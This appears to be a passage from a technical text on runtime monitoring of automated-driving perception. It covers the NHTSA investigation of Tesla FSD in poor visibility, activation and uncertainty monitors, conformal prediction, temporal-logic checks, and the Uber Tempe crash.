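On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). Its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal. NHTSA alleges that the system failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. It found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

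The monitor must alert the driver early enough to stop the car. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to react covers 56 metres before braking and another 55 metres while braking at 7 m/s². The alert therefore has to come at least 111 metres before the obstacle, or four seconds at that speed. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, the vehicle ahead becomes visible too late for the driver to stop, so the monitor must react to the fog itself.

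Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The company also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, so the agency suspects that some are missing from the count. NHTSA adds in the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, published under the same title, that Tesla had announced a "direct photon-counting" method in April 2025, which the company said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

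In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA then asked for the figures needed to evaluate any monitor: the alarm thresholds, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and the number of test images with fog, glare or dust. It also asked how much time passes between the view first becoming obscured, the system detecting this and the alert. NHTSA asked, too, why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have done so because drivers were getting too many alerts, but a yellow alert without a chime is also easier to overlook.

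Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes and on Tesla's changes to the system. Answers about error counts and the alert's colour were still due in August. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. The company did not immediately comment when Reuters reported the upgrade, but it has said before that its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after 13 October 2026, described the investigation as ongoing.

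The investigation does not establish a defect. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to the Reuters report in the Malay Mail, and it may close the case without seeking one. The nine crashes also do not show how often the monitor fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it warned drivers in time. The case does show how a monitor and the perception system it supervises can fail together. If both depend on the same cameras, dust that hides the vehicle ahead can also prevent the monitor from recognising the dust. A radar would have given the car a second source of information about the vehicle ahead.

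### The clear image

Input monitors are most useful for conditions that develop slowly and affect the whole scene, such as nightfall, fog or a dirty lens. The car then has time to slow down. The monitors can also show that the car has left the conditions in which testers measured the detector's miss rate.

The share of misses that happen in poor conditions limits how much input monitors can contribute to the risk budget. Suppose a third of dangerous misses happen in such conditions, and the monitor warns in time of 90% of these. It then catches 30% of all dangerous misses. Even a perfect input monitor would catch only a third, whereas the budget requires the other layers to catch at least 99%.

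On a dry, bright afternoon, the example car is inside its ODD, its lens is clean, and the image is sharp and easy to reconstruct, but the detector still misses the pedestrian between the vans. The input monitors correctly raise no alarm because nothing is wrong with the image. Detecting the miss would require examining the network's own computation or comparing its output with other information.

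## Monitoring the network's activations and uncertainty

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when the image is clear. To catch such errors, engineers can build a monitor that checks for signs of them in the network's activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute between the pixels and the output, or in estimates of how uncertain each output is. Both depend on the particular network, so developers have to rebuild or recalibrate the monitor whenever they retrain the detector.

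### Patterns of active neurons

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor built from a record of which neurons are active. A program runs the training images through the trained network and, for one ReLU layer near the output, records 1 for each neuron with an output above zero and 0 for the others. It stores these patterns separately for each class and uses only images that the network classified correctly.

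During driving, the monitor compares each new pattern with the stored patterns for the class the network has predicted. It counts the neurons that differ (the Hamming distance). If even the closest stored pattern differs in more than γ neurons, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and correctly classified pedestrians produced the patterns 1010, 1011 and 1110 in training. The network now classifies an object as a pedestrian, and the layer's pattern is 1000. This differs from 1010 in one neuron, so a monitor with γ = 1 accepts it. The pattern 0100 differs from its closest match, 1110, in two neurons, so the same monitor raises an alarm.

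The monitor's usefulness depends heavily on γ. Four neurons allow 16 patterns. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only the three stored patterns. With γ = 1 it accepts 10, and with γ = 2 it accepts 15, which makes it almost useless. Real layers have more neurons but the same trade-off. Cheng and colleagues found it with a handwritten-digit classifier that was wrong on 1.19% of images. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

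| Permitted difference γ | Images with an alarm | Alarms that concern an error | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor with γ = 2 rarely raises an alarm and that nearly a third of its alarms are justified, but it also misses 84% of the errors. A second test, on German stop signs, went better. As γ rose from 0 to 3, the share of images with an alarm fell from 32.9% to 4.6%, and the share of alarms that were justified rose from 10% to 55%. These percentages would fit a test with as few as 240 images, in which alarms fell from 79 to 11 and detected errors only from eight to six. The result is promising, but it may rest on very few errors.

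The method appeals to safety engineers because an alarm proves, without any assumption about probabilities, that the new pattern is further than γ from every stored one. The output may still be correct when an alarm is raised.

### Boxes and distances

An on-off pattern treats outputs of 0.01 and 50 alike. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the smallest and largest value of each neuron for each class. In its two-neuron example, the training inputs of one class produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The resulting box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns a new input with the values (0.45, 0.30) to this class, the second value is outside its range, so the monitor raises an alarm.

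A single box around scattered points encloses a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues first sort the points into clusters and draw a box around each. They enlarge the boxes if there are too many false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes another way to loosen the check, by letting a fixed number of neurons fall outside their ranges. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score for how far the neurons exceed their ranges.

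Boxes are fast. In the experiments of Henzinger and colleagues, the check took less than a millisecond per image. But a box examines each neuron separately, so it can accept a combination of values that never occurred in training. The Mahalanobis distance takes such combinations into account. For a vector of activations z and a class c, it is

D(z) = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the mean activation for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and a box that limits each neuron to values from −2 to 2 contains both. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5, because one neuron rarely rises while the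 other falls.

The drawback of the covariance matrix is that developers must estimate more numbers. For a layer of 256 neurons, they need 32,896 for the matrix, compared with 512 per class for a box.

### When there is no detection to check

All three methods compare activations with those typical of the class the network has reported. This works for a classifier, which always reports a class. The monitor that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images applies boxes to a detector and takes one set of activations for each object detected. It can therefore flag a runway detected in the wrong place, but not one the detector misses. In driving, such a monitor would likewise be unable to flag a missed pedestrian.

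Cheng and colleagues expected their method to work on detectors that divide the image into a grid and let each cell propose objects. Engineers could then also store the patterns of cells where the network correctly detects no object, and the monitor could raise an alarm when a cell with no detection has an unusual pattern. But with 10,000 cells per frame, even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per cell would produce an average of one false alarm per frame, or 20 per second.

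Another solution is to summarise the activations of the whole frame and train a small second network to recognise frames in which the detector has missed something. *TRIM* does this for a lidar detector on nuScenes. It describes each channel (one of the maps of values that an inner layer computes) by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The second network processes these statistics for four successive frames. A frame counts as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in about 15% of the test frames.

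The best version had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. An untrained monitor based on the distance to the 50 most similar error-free training frames reached 0.617. The detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because crowded frames contain both more misses and more high-scoring objects.

An AUROC of 0.704 is a real signal but a weak one, as the false-alarm rates of the best version show:

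| Error frames detected | Error-free frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At 20 frames per second, even the first setting would produce about four false alarms a second. *TRIM* therefore presents the monitor as a supplement to other evidence that needs little computation. The second network takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract the statistics.

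A slightly different version of the monitor predicted errors 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as errors in the current frame, with AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.692 respectively. This could help the vehicle slow down early, but it also suggests that the monitor mostly recognises difficult scenes, or misses that last for seconds, rather than the moment a particular person goes undetected. The pedestrian between the vans has only just become visible, so the earlier frames can at most show that the street is cluttered.

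*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) reports better scores for camera detectors. Its monitor combines activations from four layers and learns how much weight to give each. Across two detectors and two driving-image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, the monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. It failed to flag 3% to 21% of the frames in which the detector missed an object.

The 3% is hard to judge because Keser and Knoll do not report the false-alarm rate. Their other figures imply that about 31% of the alarms in that test were false. The AUROC in the same test was 0.72, the lowest of the four. On BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, a simple monitor trained on the detector's confidence scores came within 0.02 of theirs in AUROC. Access to the inner layers therefore improved AUROC little there, although it added between 0.06 and 0.11 on KITTI.

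### Choosing the layer and the threshold

Early layers preserve fine detail, while the features in late layers correspond more closely to classes such as "pedestrian". Cheng's and Henzinger's teams both chose to monitor layers near the output because of this closer link to classes. In *TRIM*, however, combining an early and a middle layer worked best, and adding a later one made the result worse. Keser and Knoll's monitor gave most weight to the second of four layers on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, and almost none to the first on either. Ferreira and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that there is no agreed rule for choosing layers.

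Developers therefore have to test the monitor on several layers, using labelled examples of objects their own detector missed. They can also monitor several layers at once, as Henzinger and colleagues do, and accept an output only if every layer looks normal. This catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, since any layer can raise one. Within a layer, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that matter most for a class, which they select by computing how much a small change in each neuron changes the class output. For the stop sign, they monitored a quarter of the 84 neurons.

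Setting the thresholds also requires labelled data. Cheng and colleagues raise γ step by step on validation images until an alarm is likely to mean an error. For boxes and distances, developers can set the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate, as for an autoencoder. Trying ten layers with ten thresholds each and reporting the best of the 100 results will overstate how well the monitor works, so the final measurement needs data that was not used to choose the layer or threshold.

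### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty estimates attach a measure of doubt to the network's output. The literature separates two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, for instance when a van hides most of a pedestrian or rain blurs the pedestrian's outline. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as with the person in the dinosaur costume. More training images would reduce the doubt about the costume, but not the doubt caused by the van blocking the view.

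A detector can learn to estimate the noise in its own measurements. For each box coordinate it outputs a value ŷ and a standard deviation σ, and developers train it with the loss

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term penalises errors less when σ is large, and the second penalises a large σ. If the network is typically wrong by 4 pixels on half-hidden people, the loss is smallest when it outputs σ = 4 for them. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that such estimates rise with occlusion, distance and poor image quality. The estimates do not show where the network lacks training data, because it learned σ from the same images as its other outputs.

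### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

Softmax scores add up to 1 for any raw outputs, so this sum does not show that a score is the probability of being right. Suppose a network has two raw outputs that differ by 2, which gives the leading class a score of 0.88. If a developer doubles all raw outputs, that score rises to 0.98, but the network still picks the same class for every image and makes the same errors. The two scores therefore cannot both be the probability that the network is right.

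A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency:

P(correct | score = s) = s

Of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9, about 900 should be correct. If only 750 are, the detector is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages this gap across all score ranges, weighted by the number of detections in each. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all raw outputs by a constant T, which developers fit on held-out data. With T = 4, a difference of 10 between two raw outputs shrinks to 2.5, and the score falls from 0.99995 to 0.92.

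Calibration is useful, but calibrated scores do not necessarily distinguish correct detections from incorrect ones. For example, a detector that gives every detection a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The calibration calculation also leaves out every pedestrian the detector fails to detect.

### Asking the network several times

A single network gives one output per image, which doesn't show whether a slightly different network would have given the same one. A Bayesian neural network can show this in principle, but Ferreira and colleagues note that exact Bayesian methods are far too slow for a moving car. Engineers therefore use approximations that compare a few outputs.

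Monte Carlo dropout gets these answers from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on:

1. The software runs the same image through the network, say, ten times, with different neurons set to zero each time.
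2. It groups detections that overlap and have the same class.
3. For each group, it averages the boxes and scores, and computes how much they vary.

A deep ensemble follows the same steps with networks trained separately from different random weights. The software uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, instead of having the networks vote as redundant channels do.

Comparing the four networks' scores can show whether uncertainty comes from noise in the image or from gaps in what the networks have learned. If all four give a shape beside the van a pedestrian score of 0.5, their agreement indicates that the image is ambiguous. If two give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but each network is confident and their scores conflict. The entropy of the average score, a measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit in both cases. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual scores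 gives the disagreement between the networks, which is 0 bits in the first case and 0.71 bits in the second.

Repeated passes can also detect a pedestrian whom a single pass misses. If each pass has an independent 30% chance of detecting her, the probability that at least one of ten will detect her is 97%. But if all ten passes miss her for the same reason, the software has no detections of her to group and reports no uncertainty about her.

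These methods need considerable computation. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, ten take 200, while the example car receives a new frame every 50. An ensemble can run on parallel processors, but ten networks need ten times the training and memory. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Mercedes-Benz, reduces the computation for one family of detectors, which search the image with a set of learned queries. The method runs several sets of queries side by side without letting them influence each other, and most of the network processes the image only once. It performed comparably to Monte Carlo dropout. Combined with dropout, it beat a deep ensemble on several measures in tests that included ordinary and artificially foggy city streets.

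*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports less encouraging results on nuScenes. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles were less accurate than single-pass methods, and their uncertainty estimates were worse and mostly overconfident. Additional passes did not help. The paper attributes the poor results to the grouping step, because it is hard to tell in a crowded scene which boxes from different passes belong to the same object. A car driving in a city needs good estimates in such scenes, for example beside a pavement full of people.

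Uncertainty seems more useful for filtering out phantom objects than for detecting missed ones. In *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), false detections had about 6 to 11 times as much uncertainty in position and size as correct ones. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections removed about 32% of the false ones, which would prevent some unnecessary braking. But the filter also turns the other 5% of correct detections into new misses, so a car should not simply discard uncertain pedestrian detections.

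### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any score into a decision with a stated error rate, without assuming that the score is a probability. Developers need a set of labelled calibration cases that they did not use in training. For the example car, the procedure could be as follows:

1. The developers collect 999 independent encounters with pedestrians.
2. For each, they compute a score that is high when the detector did badly, here 1 minus its confidence in the pedestrian. A pedestrian with no entry at all gets a score of 1.
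3. They sort the scores and choose a target error rate α, here 1%.
4. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of cases and the brackets mean rounding up. This standard rule also appears in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026). With n = 999, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

If that score is 0.82, the software keeps every candidate with a confidence of at least 0.18. It therefore passes the pedestrian detection with a confidence of 0.35 to the planning software, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would discard it.

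The software keeps a new pedestrian with a probability of at least 99%, provided that the new encounter and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 990 of these places are at or below the threshold. This guarantee holds for any network, even a bad detector.

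The guarantee also becomes useless if the detector misses too many pedestrians. If ten of the 999 pedestrians have no entry, the 990th smallest score is 1, and the software has to treat every place in the image as a possible pedestrian. The procedure also doesn't limit the number of phantom objects. A stricter target needs more data, because the rank must not exceed n. For the error rate of one in 10 million in the risk budget, developers would need about 10 million labelled encounters.

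Developers can apply the same idea to the position of a box. Ries and colleagues put an interval around each of the four box coordinates. To keep the error rate for the whole box to at most α, they allow each coordinate an error rate of α/4, for example 0.25% each for a total of at most 1%. They compared fixed-width intervals with intervals proportional to the detector's own σ, which are narrow for a clearly visible person and wide for a half-hidden one. On three driving image datasets, the proportional intervals fitted the objects more closely, with up to 19% higher overlap, and contained the true values about as often. The intervals help the planning software determine how much room to leave around a detected pedestrian, but they don't help with pedestrians the detector missed.

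### What 99% can conceal

The guarantee holds only on average over all encounters. Suppose 2% of the example car's encounters with pedestrians happen at night, and the software keeps every pedestrian by day but only half of those at night. The overall rate is 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50% = 99%, as promised. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns of this limitation, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows it on medical images, where the guarantee held overall but not for individual classes.

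The average also depends on the mix of scenes. If winter raises the share of night-time encounters to 30%, the overall rate falls to 85%, even though the detector and the difficulty of each scene are unchanged. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* reports that a change in the mix of classes was also enough to break the guarantee.

Developers can calibrate day and night separately, but if 2% of encounters happen at night, they would have to record about 50,000 encounters to get 999 at night. Ries and colleagues found that separate calibration for each class of object improved coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals. But separate calibration works only for groups that the car can recognise while driving and that developers have thought of, and they are unlikely to think of a group such as kneeling people in dark coats.

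Exchangeability also fails in ordinary ways. For example, 999 successive video frames cover only 50 seconds of a single street, and encounters from Munich in summer are not exchangeable with encounters from Hamburg in November.

A shift does not always reduce coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) used conformal prediction on nuScenes to forecast where vehicles would drive. With a target of 90%, calibration on slow traffic gave 89.7% coverage for slow traffic and 99.8% for fast traffic. The paper treats this as confirmation that coverage holds or improves under a shift in speed. The more likely explanation, which the paper also gives, is that fast vehicles follow straighter paths and are easier to predict. Coverage would probably have fallen below 90% if the researchers had calibrated on fast traffic and tested on slow traffic.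 Safety engineers usually worry about this kind of shift, from easy conditions to hard ones.

### Linking uncertainty to hazards and the ODD

The same uncertainty reading can require different responses on a dry road and in heavy rain. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine uncertainty readings with the driving conditions. Their example is a self-parking car that must avoid hitting a pedestrian who appears from behind an obstacle.

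They start with a hazard analysis and a fault tree, whose events include "the detector does not find the object". They then link each event to measurable conditions. For instance, fog is in the most severe class when visibility is below 60 metres, and rain counts as heavy when more than 0.77 centimetres falls per hour.

The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes feeding into it. Further nodes cover how well the training data represent the relevant scenarios, how much the outputs vary under Monte Carlo dropout, and how thoroughly developers have tested the detector. While the car drives, the software enters the current weather, light and speed into the Bayesian network, which computes a confidence value.

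With invented numbers, part of such a table could look like this:

| Variation under dropout | Weather | Probability that the detector is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | 99% |
| Low | Heavy rain | 90% |
| High | Clear | 80% |
| High | Heavy rain | 40% |

Unlike a bare uncertainty score, this approach lets engineers trace each condition to a hazard and see why the confidence value fell. It also lowers confidence in heavy rain even if the ten dropout passes agree, so the result depends less on the network's own signals.

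The method's weakness is the numbers in its tables. Experts fill in the first tables, and developers can refine them later with simulation data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the method in the driving simulator CARLA, but they do not measure how many of the detector's errors the confidence value would catch. Data alone would not be enough either, because an engineer has to catch faulty rules by hand. For example, one of the ODD rules that their software learned from simulated drives appears to permit fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is below 2.6 kilometres and to forbid it when visibility is better.

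### Shared blind spots

A serious objection to every method that relies on the network's own signals is that the network may already have lost the information the method needs. Suppose the detector's first layers compute the same values for the pedestrian's dark coat as for the shadow of the van. The later layers, the pattern monitor, the distance score and the confidence estimate all work with these values, so none of them can recover the difference. The activations look like those of a familiar empty street, and the monitor raises no alarm. An ensemble only partly solves this problem, because its members have different weights but share any gaps in the labels.

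The objection doesn't apply to every miss. A pedestrian with a score of 0.35 has left clear traces in the network and is missed only because her score is below the threshold. The trained monitors for lidar and camera detectors did better than chance, so some misses must leave traces in the activations. Developers can estimate how many leave traces in their own detector by lowering the threshold almost to zero and counting how many of the missed pedestrians then appear in its output. If 60 out of 100 do, no monitor based on the detector's scores can point to the other 40, though a monitor of the inner layers may catch a few of them.

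In the risk budget, the other layers of the safety concept have to catch 99% of the detector's misses. A monitor that caught half of the misses, in time and independently of those layers, would lower their requirement to 98%. Even half is optimistic, because at the false-alarm rates reported for driving data, the car could respond to the monitor's alarms only mildly, for example by giving more weight to the lidar. The car needs information that did not pass through the network to find a pedestrian who has left no trace in any of the network's layers.

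## Checking the output against time, physics and other sensors

A pedestrian the network misses still reflects laser light, has a height within a known range, and cannot disappear from the lane in a twentieth of a second. Engineers can write such facts as rules and check the detector's output against them while the car drives. The rules don't depend on how the network works, so they stay valid when developers retrain it.

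One rule checks whether an object's size in the image fits its reported distance and class. An object of height H at distance Z appears h = f·H/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, about 1,660 for the example car. A box 113 pixels tall at 25 metres fits a person 1.7 metres tall. If the detector reported a person in the same box at 60 metres, that person would be 4.1 metres tall, so either the distance or the class must be wrong.

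Speed is harder to check. If a pedestrian's reported position moves one metre sideways between two frames 50 ms apart, the implied speed is 20 m/s, about twice that of a sprinter. But the detector's contract allows a sideways error of 0.5 metres in each frame, so a person standing still can appear to move at that speed. Over half a second, the same errors add at most 2 m/s, so a speed check is much more useful over ten frames than over one.

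### Two rules and five frames

The following two rules could help protect the pedestrian between the vans. Their tolerances are illustrative and combine the position errors in the contract with a running speed of 5 m/s. Before applying them, the software corrects all positions for the car's own movement.

- Persistence rule: once the detector has reported a road user in two successive frames, every later frame must contain a report of any class near the last reported position. If Δt is the time since that report, "near" means at most 2 + 5Δt metres away along the road and 1 + 5Δt metres to the side. The rule lapses if the place leaves the camera's view or another object hides it.
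- Lidar rule: every group of at least ten lidar points that rises 20 centimetres or more above the road, within 25 metres and in or next to the lane, needs a report of any class at most 1.5 metres away along the road and 1 metre to the side.

Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in frames one and two, misses her in frames three and four, and misclassifies her as a cyclist in frame five. The lidar completes one sweep every two frames.

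| Frame | Time | Detector's report | Persistence rule | Lidar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | Pedestrian, 25.4 m ahead | Does not apply yet | No new sweep |
| 2 | 0.05 s | Pedestrian, 24.0 m ahead | Starts to apply | Points at 24.3 m match the report |
| 3 | 0.10 s | Nothing | Alarm | No new sweep |
| 4 | 0.15 s | Nothing | Alarm | Alarm: points at 22.9 m without a report |
| 5 | 0.20 s | Cyclist, 22.5 m ahead | Satisfied | No new sweep |

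The persistence rule raises the alarm earlier, but only because the detector had already found her. If the detector misses her from the start, the persistence rule never applies, and the lidar rule raises the first alarm in frame two.

The contract allows one missing frame in five, so the car should not brake hard after frame three. The planning software can keep the pedestrian in its list at her predicted position and release the accelerator. After frame four, when both rules have raised an alarm, the car can brake. A tracker usually drops an object after a fixed number of missed frames, but under the persistence rule a person stays in the list unless something explains the disappearance.

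A detector that misses one frame in ten violates the persistence rule about twice a second for every person in view, so a single violation justifies only a mild response. Ferreira and colleagues note that checks built on knowledge of one application seem to raise more false alarms than general ones, and that experts have to redesign these specific checks for each task.

### Rules as formulas

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events, which a program can check step by step. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). A version of the persistence rule that tolerates one missing frame is

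G(tracked ∧ visible → F≤0.05 s reported)

The formula requires that whenever the car is tracking a person and nothing hides that person, the detector reports something at that place in the current frame or the next one, 0.05 seconds later. In the sequence above, the car tracks the pedestrian from frame two. Frames three and four contain no report, so the formula becomes false in frame four.

The formula is exact, but "tracked" and "visible" come from perception software that may be wrong. Many other conditions need another detector before anyone can write a formula about them. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoid building a detector for each condition by writing formulas over learned representations.

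An encoder network turns each image into a vector called an embedding, and similar scenes should get nearby vectors. The engineer supplies reference images of a condition, such as a robot's gripper not holding an object. The condition counts as true if the current embedding is within a distance ε of any reference embedding. The engineer can then combine these conditions with the temporal operators G (always), F (eventually) and U (until).

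In one example, the threshold ε is 0.409, and the distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the last exceeds the threshold, so "always not holding" becomes false at the fourth image, when the gripper grasps the object. The margin had shrunk to 0.006 by the third image, so the condition was already close to failing.

Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold ε either to give the best balance of precision and recall or by conformal prediction. For the conformal threshold, they take from each calibration run the largest distance among the images in which the condition really held. With 40 runs and an error rate of 10%, ε is the 37th smallest of these values. If a new run is exchangeable with the others, there is at least a 90% probability that the monitor recognises the condition in every image of that run where it holds. Because the guarantee covers whole runs,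 it does not require errors in successive frames to be independent.

The test used a simulated toy car that moves at 1 m/s. For the rule "always avoid the obstacle zone", the monitor recognised 94% of the images in which the car was in the zone (its recall), and 69% of its alarms were correct. It agreed with the true state in 96.5% of images, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have agreed in about 93%, because the published figures imply that the car was in the zone in only about 7% of images. The conformal threshold raised recall from 83% to 93% for reaching a goal but lowered it from 94% to 92% for avoiding the obstacle.

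On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the better of two rival monitors. On real robot recordings, it scored 0.81 and got the order of events right in four of five episodes. A vision-language model scored 0.39 on the same recordings, but it was a small model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that people cannot fully interpret the conditions, and that the monitor works only if the encoder separates the relevant concepts well. The second limitation would matter a great deal in traffic, because the pedestrian fills only about 0.2% of the frame and may barely change the image's embedding. None of the tests used road scenes.

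### The connected dependability cage

Rules about individual objects leave open which disagreements between sensors matter. A camera and a lidar have different ranges and fields of view, so their object lists differ all the time. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, restrict the comparison to the area the car could soon enter. Their design works as follows:

1. The software computes a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. For the example car, the zone would have to reach at least 20.7 metres ahead, the stopping distance from 50 km/h.
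2. Several perception models, for instance one for the camera and one for the lidar, each produce a list of objects. A "function monitor" ignores everything outside the zone.
3. Inside the zone, it compares the class, distance and box size of matching objects. The permitted differences come from the hazard analysis.
4. If a model deviates too far from the others, the monitor raises an alarm, and a voter excludes that model's results from fusion. A majority of models must confirm each object.
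5. Separately, an "anomaly monitor" searches the camera image for unfamiliar objects or behaviour, using an autoencoder or a similar network.
6. If it finds any, the car switches to a simpler perception program that groups lidar points and sorts them by fixed shapes and sizes, with cylinders for pedestrians and rectangles for vehicles. The car then drives on with restrictions or stops.

After any alarm, the car also records the scene for retraining.

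The majority requirement in step four could be dangerous. If the camera and radar models miss the pedestrian and only the lidar model finds her, the voter excludes the one correct result. The alarm still goes off, but her safety then depends on whether the car brakes in response or follows the majority result. It would be safer to brake for any object that even one reliable channel reports in the zone, and use the majority vote only for less urgent decisions.

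The evaluation by Aslam and colleagues consists of two staged scenes with one Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, although their abstract refers to extensive vehicle testing. In one scene, they put a box on the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor detected the contradiction and the car made an emergency stop.

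In the other scene, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the scene. This time the model recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the model had learned this scene, but not that it would recognise another person lying on another street.

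The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates and describes its evaluation as qualitative. With only two models, the voter could not form a majority against either one. Aslam and colleagues say they have not yet validated the switch to the simpler perception program. That program may perform poorly on the scene they staged, because a person lying down does not look like an upright cylinder.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

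A real collision is a harder test for all these checks. At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving at about 72 km/h. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted behaviour |
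|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | Unknown (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown in turn | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

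The sensors detected the woman early, and the software tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

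The persistence rule would have raised no alarm, because the software reported an object throughout and the rule accepts any class. The lidar rule would have raised none either, since the lidar points had a matching object. Other checks could have found the contradiction:

| Check | Approximate first alarm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An object predicted to be stationary must not move more than 1 m | 4.5 s before impact | At 1.5 m/s, she walked 1 m within 0.7 s of the first lidar report |
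| An object must not lose a class it already had | 3.8 s | "Vehicle" became "unknown" |
| An object must not change from one named class to another | 2.6 s | "Vehicle" became "bicycle" |
| The image must not contain anything unfamiliar | 2 s at the earliest | She was not visible in the camera recordings before then |
| Models must agree inside the safe zone | 2 to 1.5 s | The stopping distance was 39 m, and she reached the car's lane at 1.5 s |

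The check on stationary objects would have given the most time to brake. The car was about 86 metres away 4.5 seconds before impact, so braking at 2.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time, even after a half-second delay. The check is simple, but it requires the earlier positions that Uber's software ignored.

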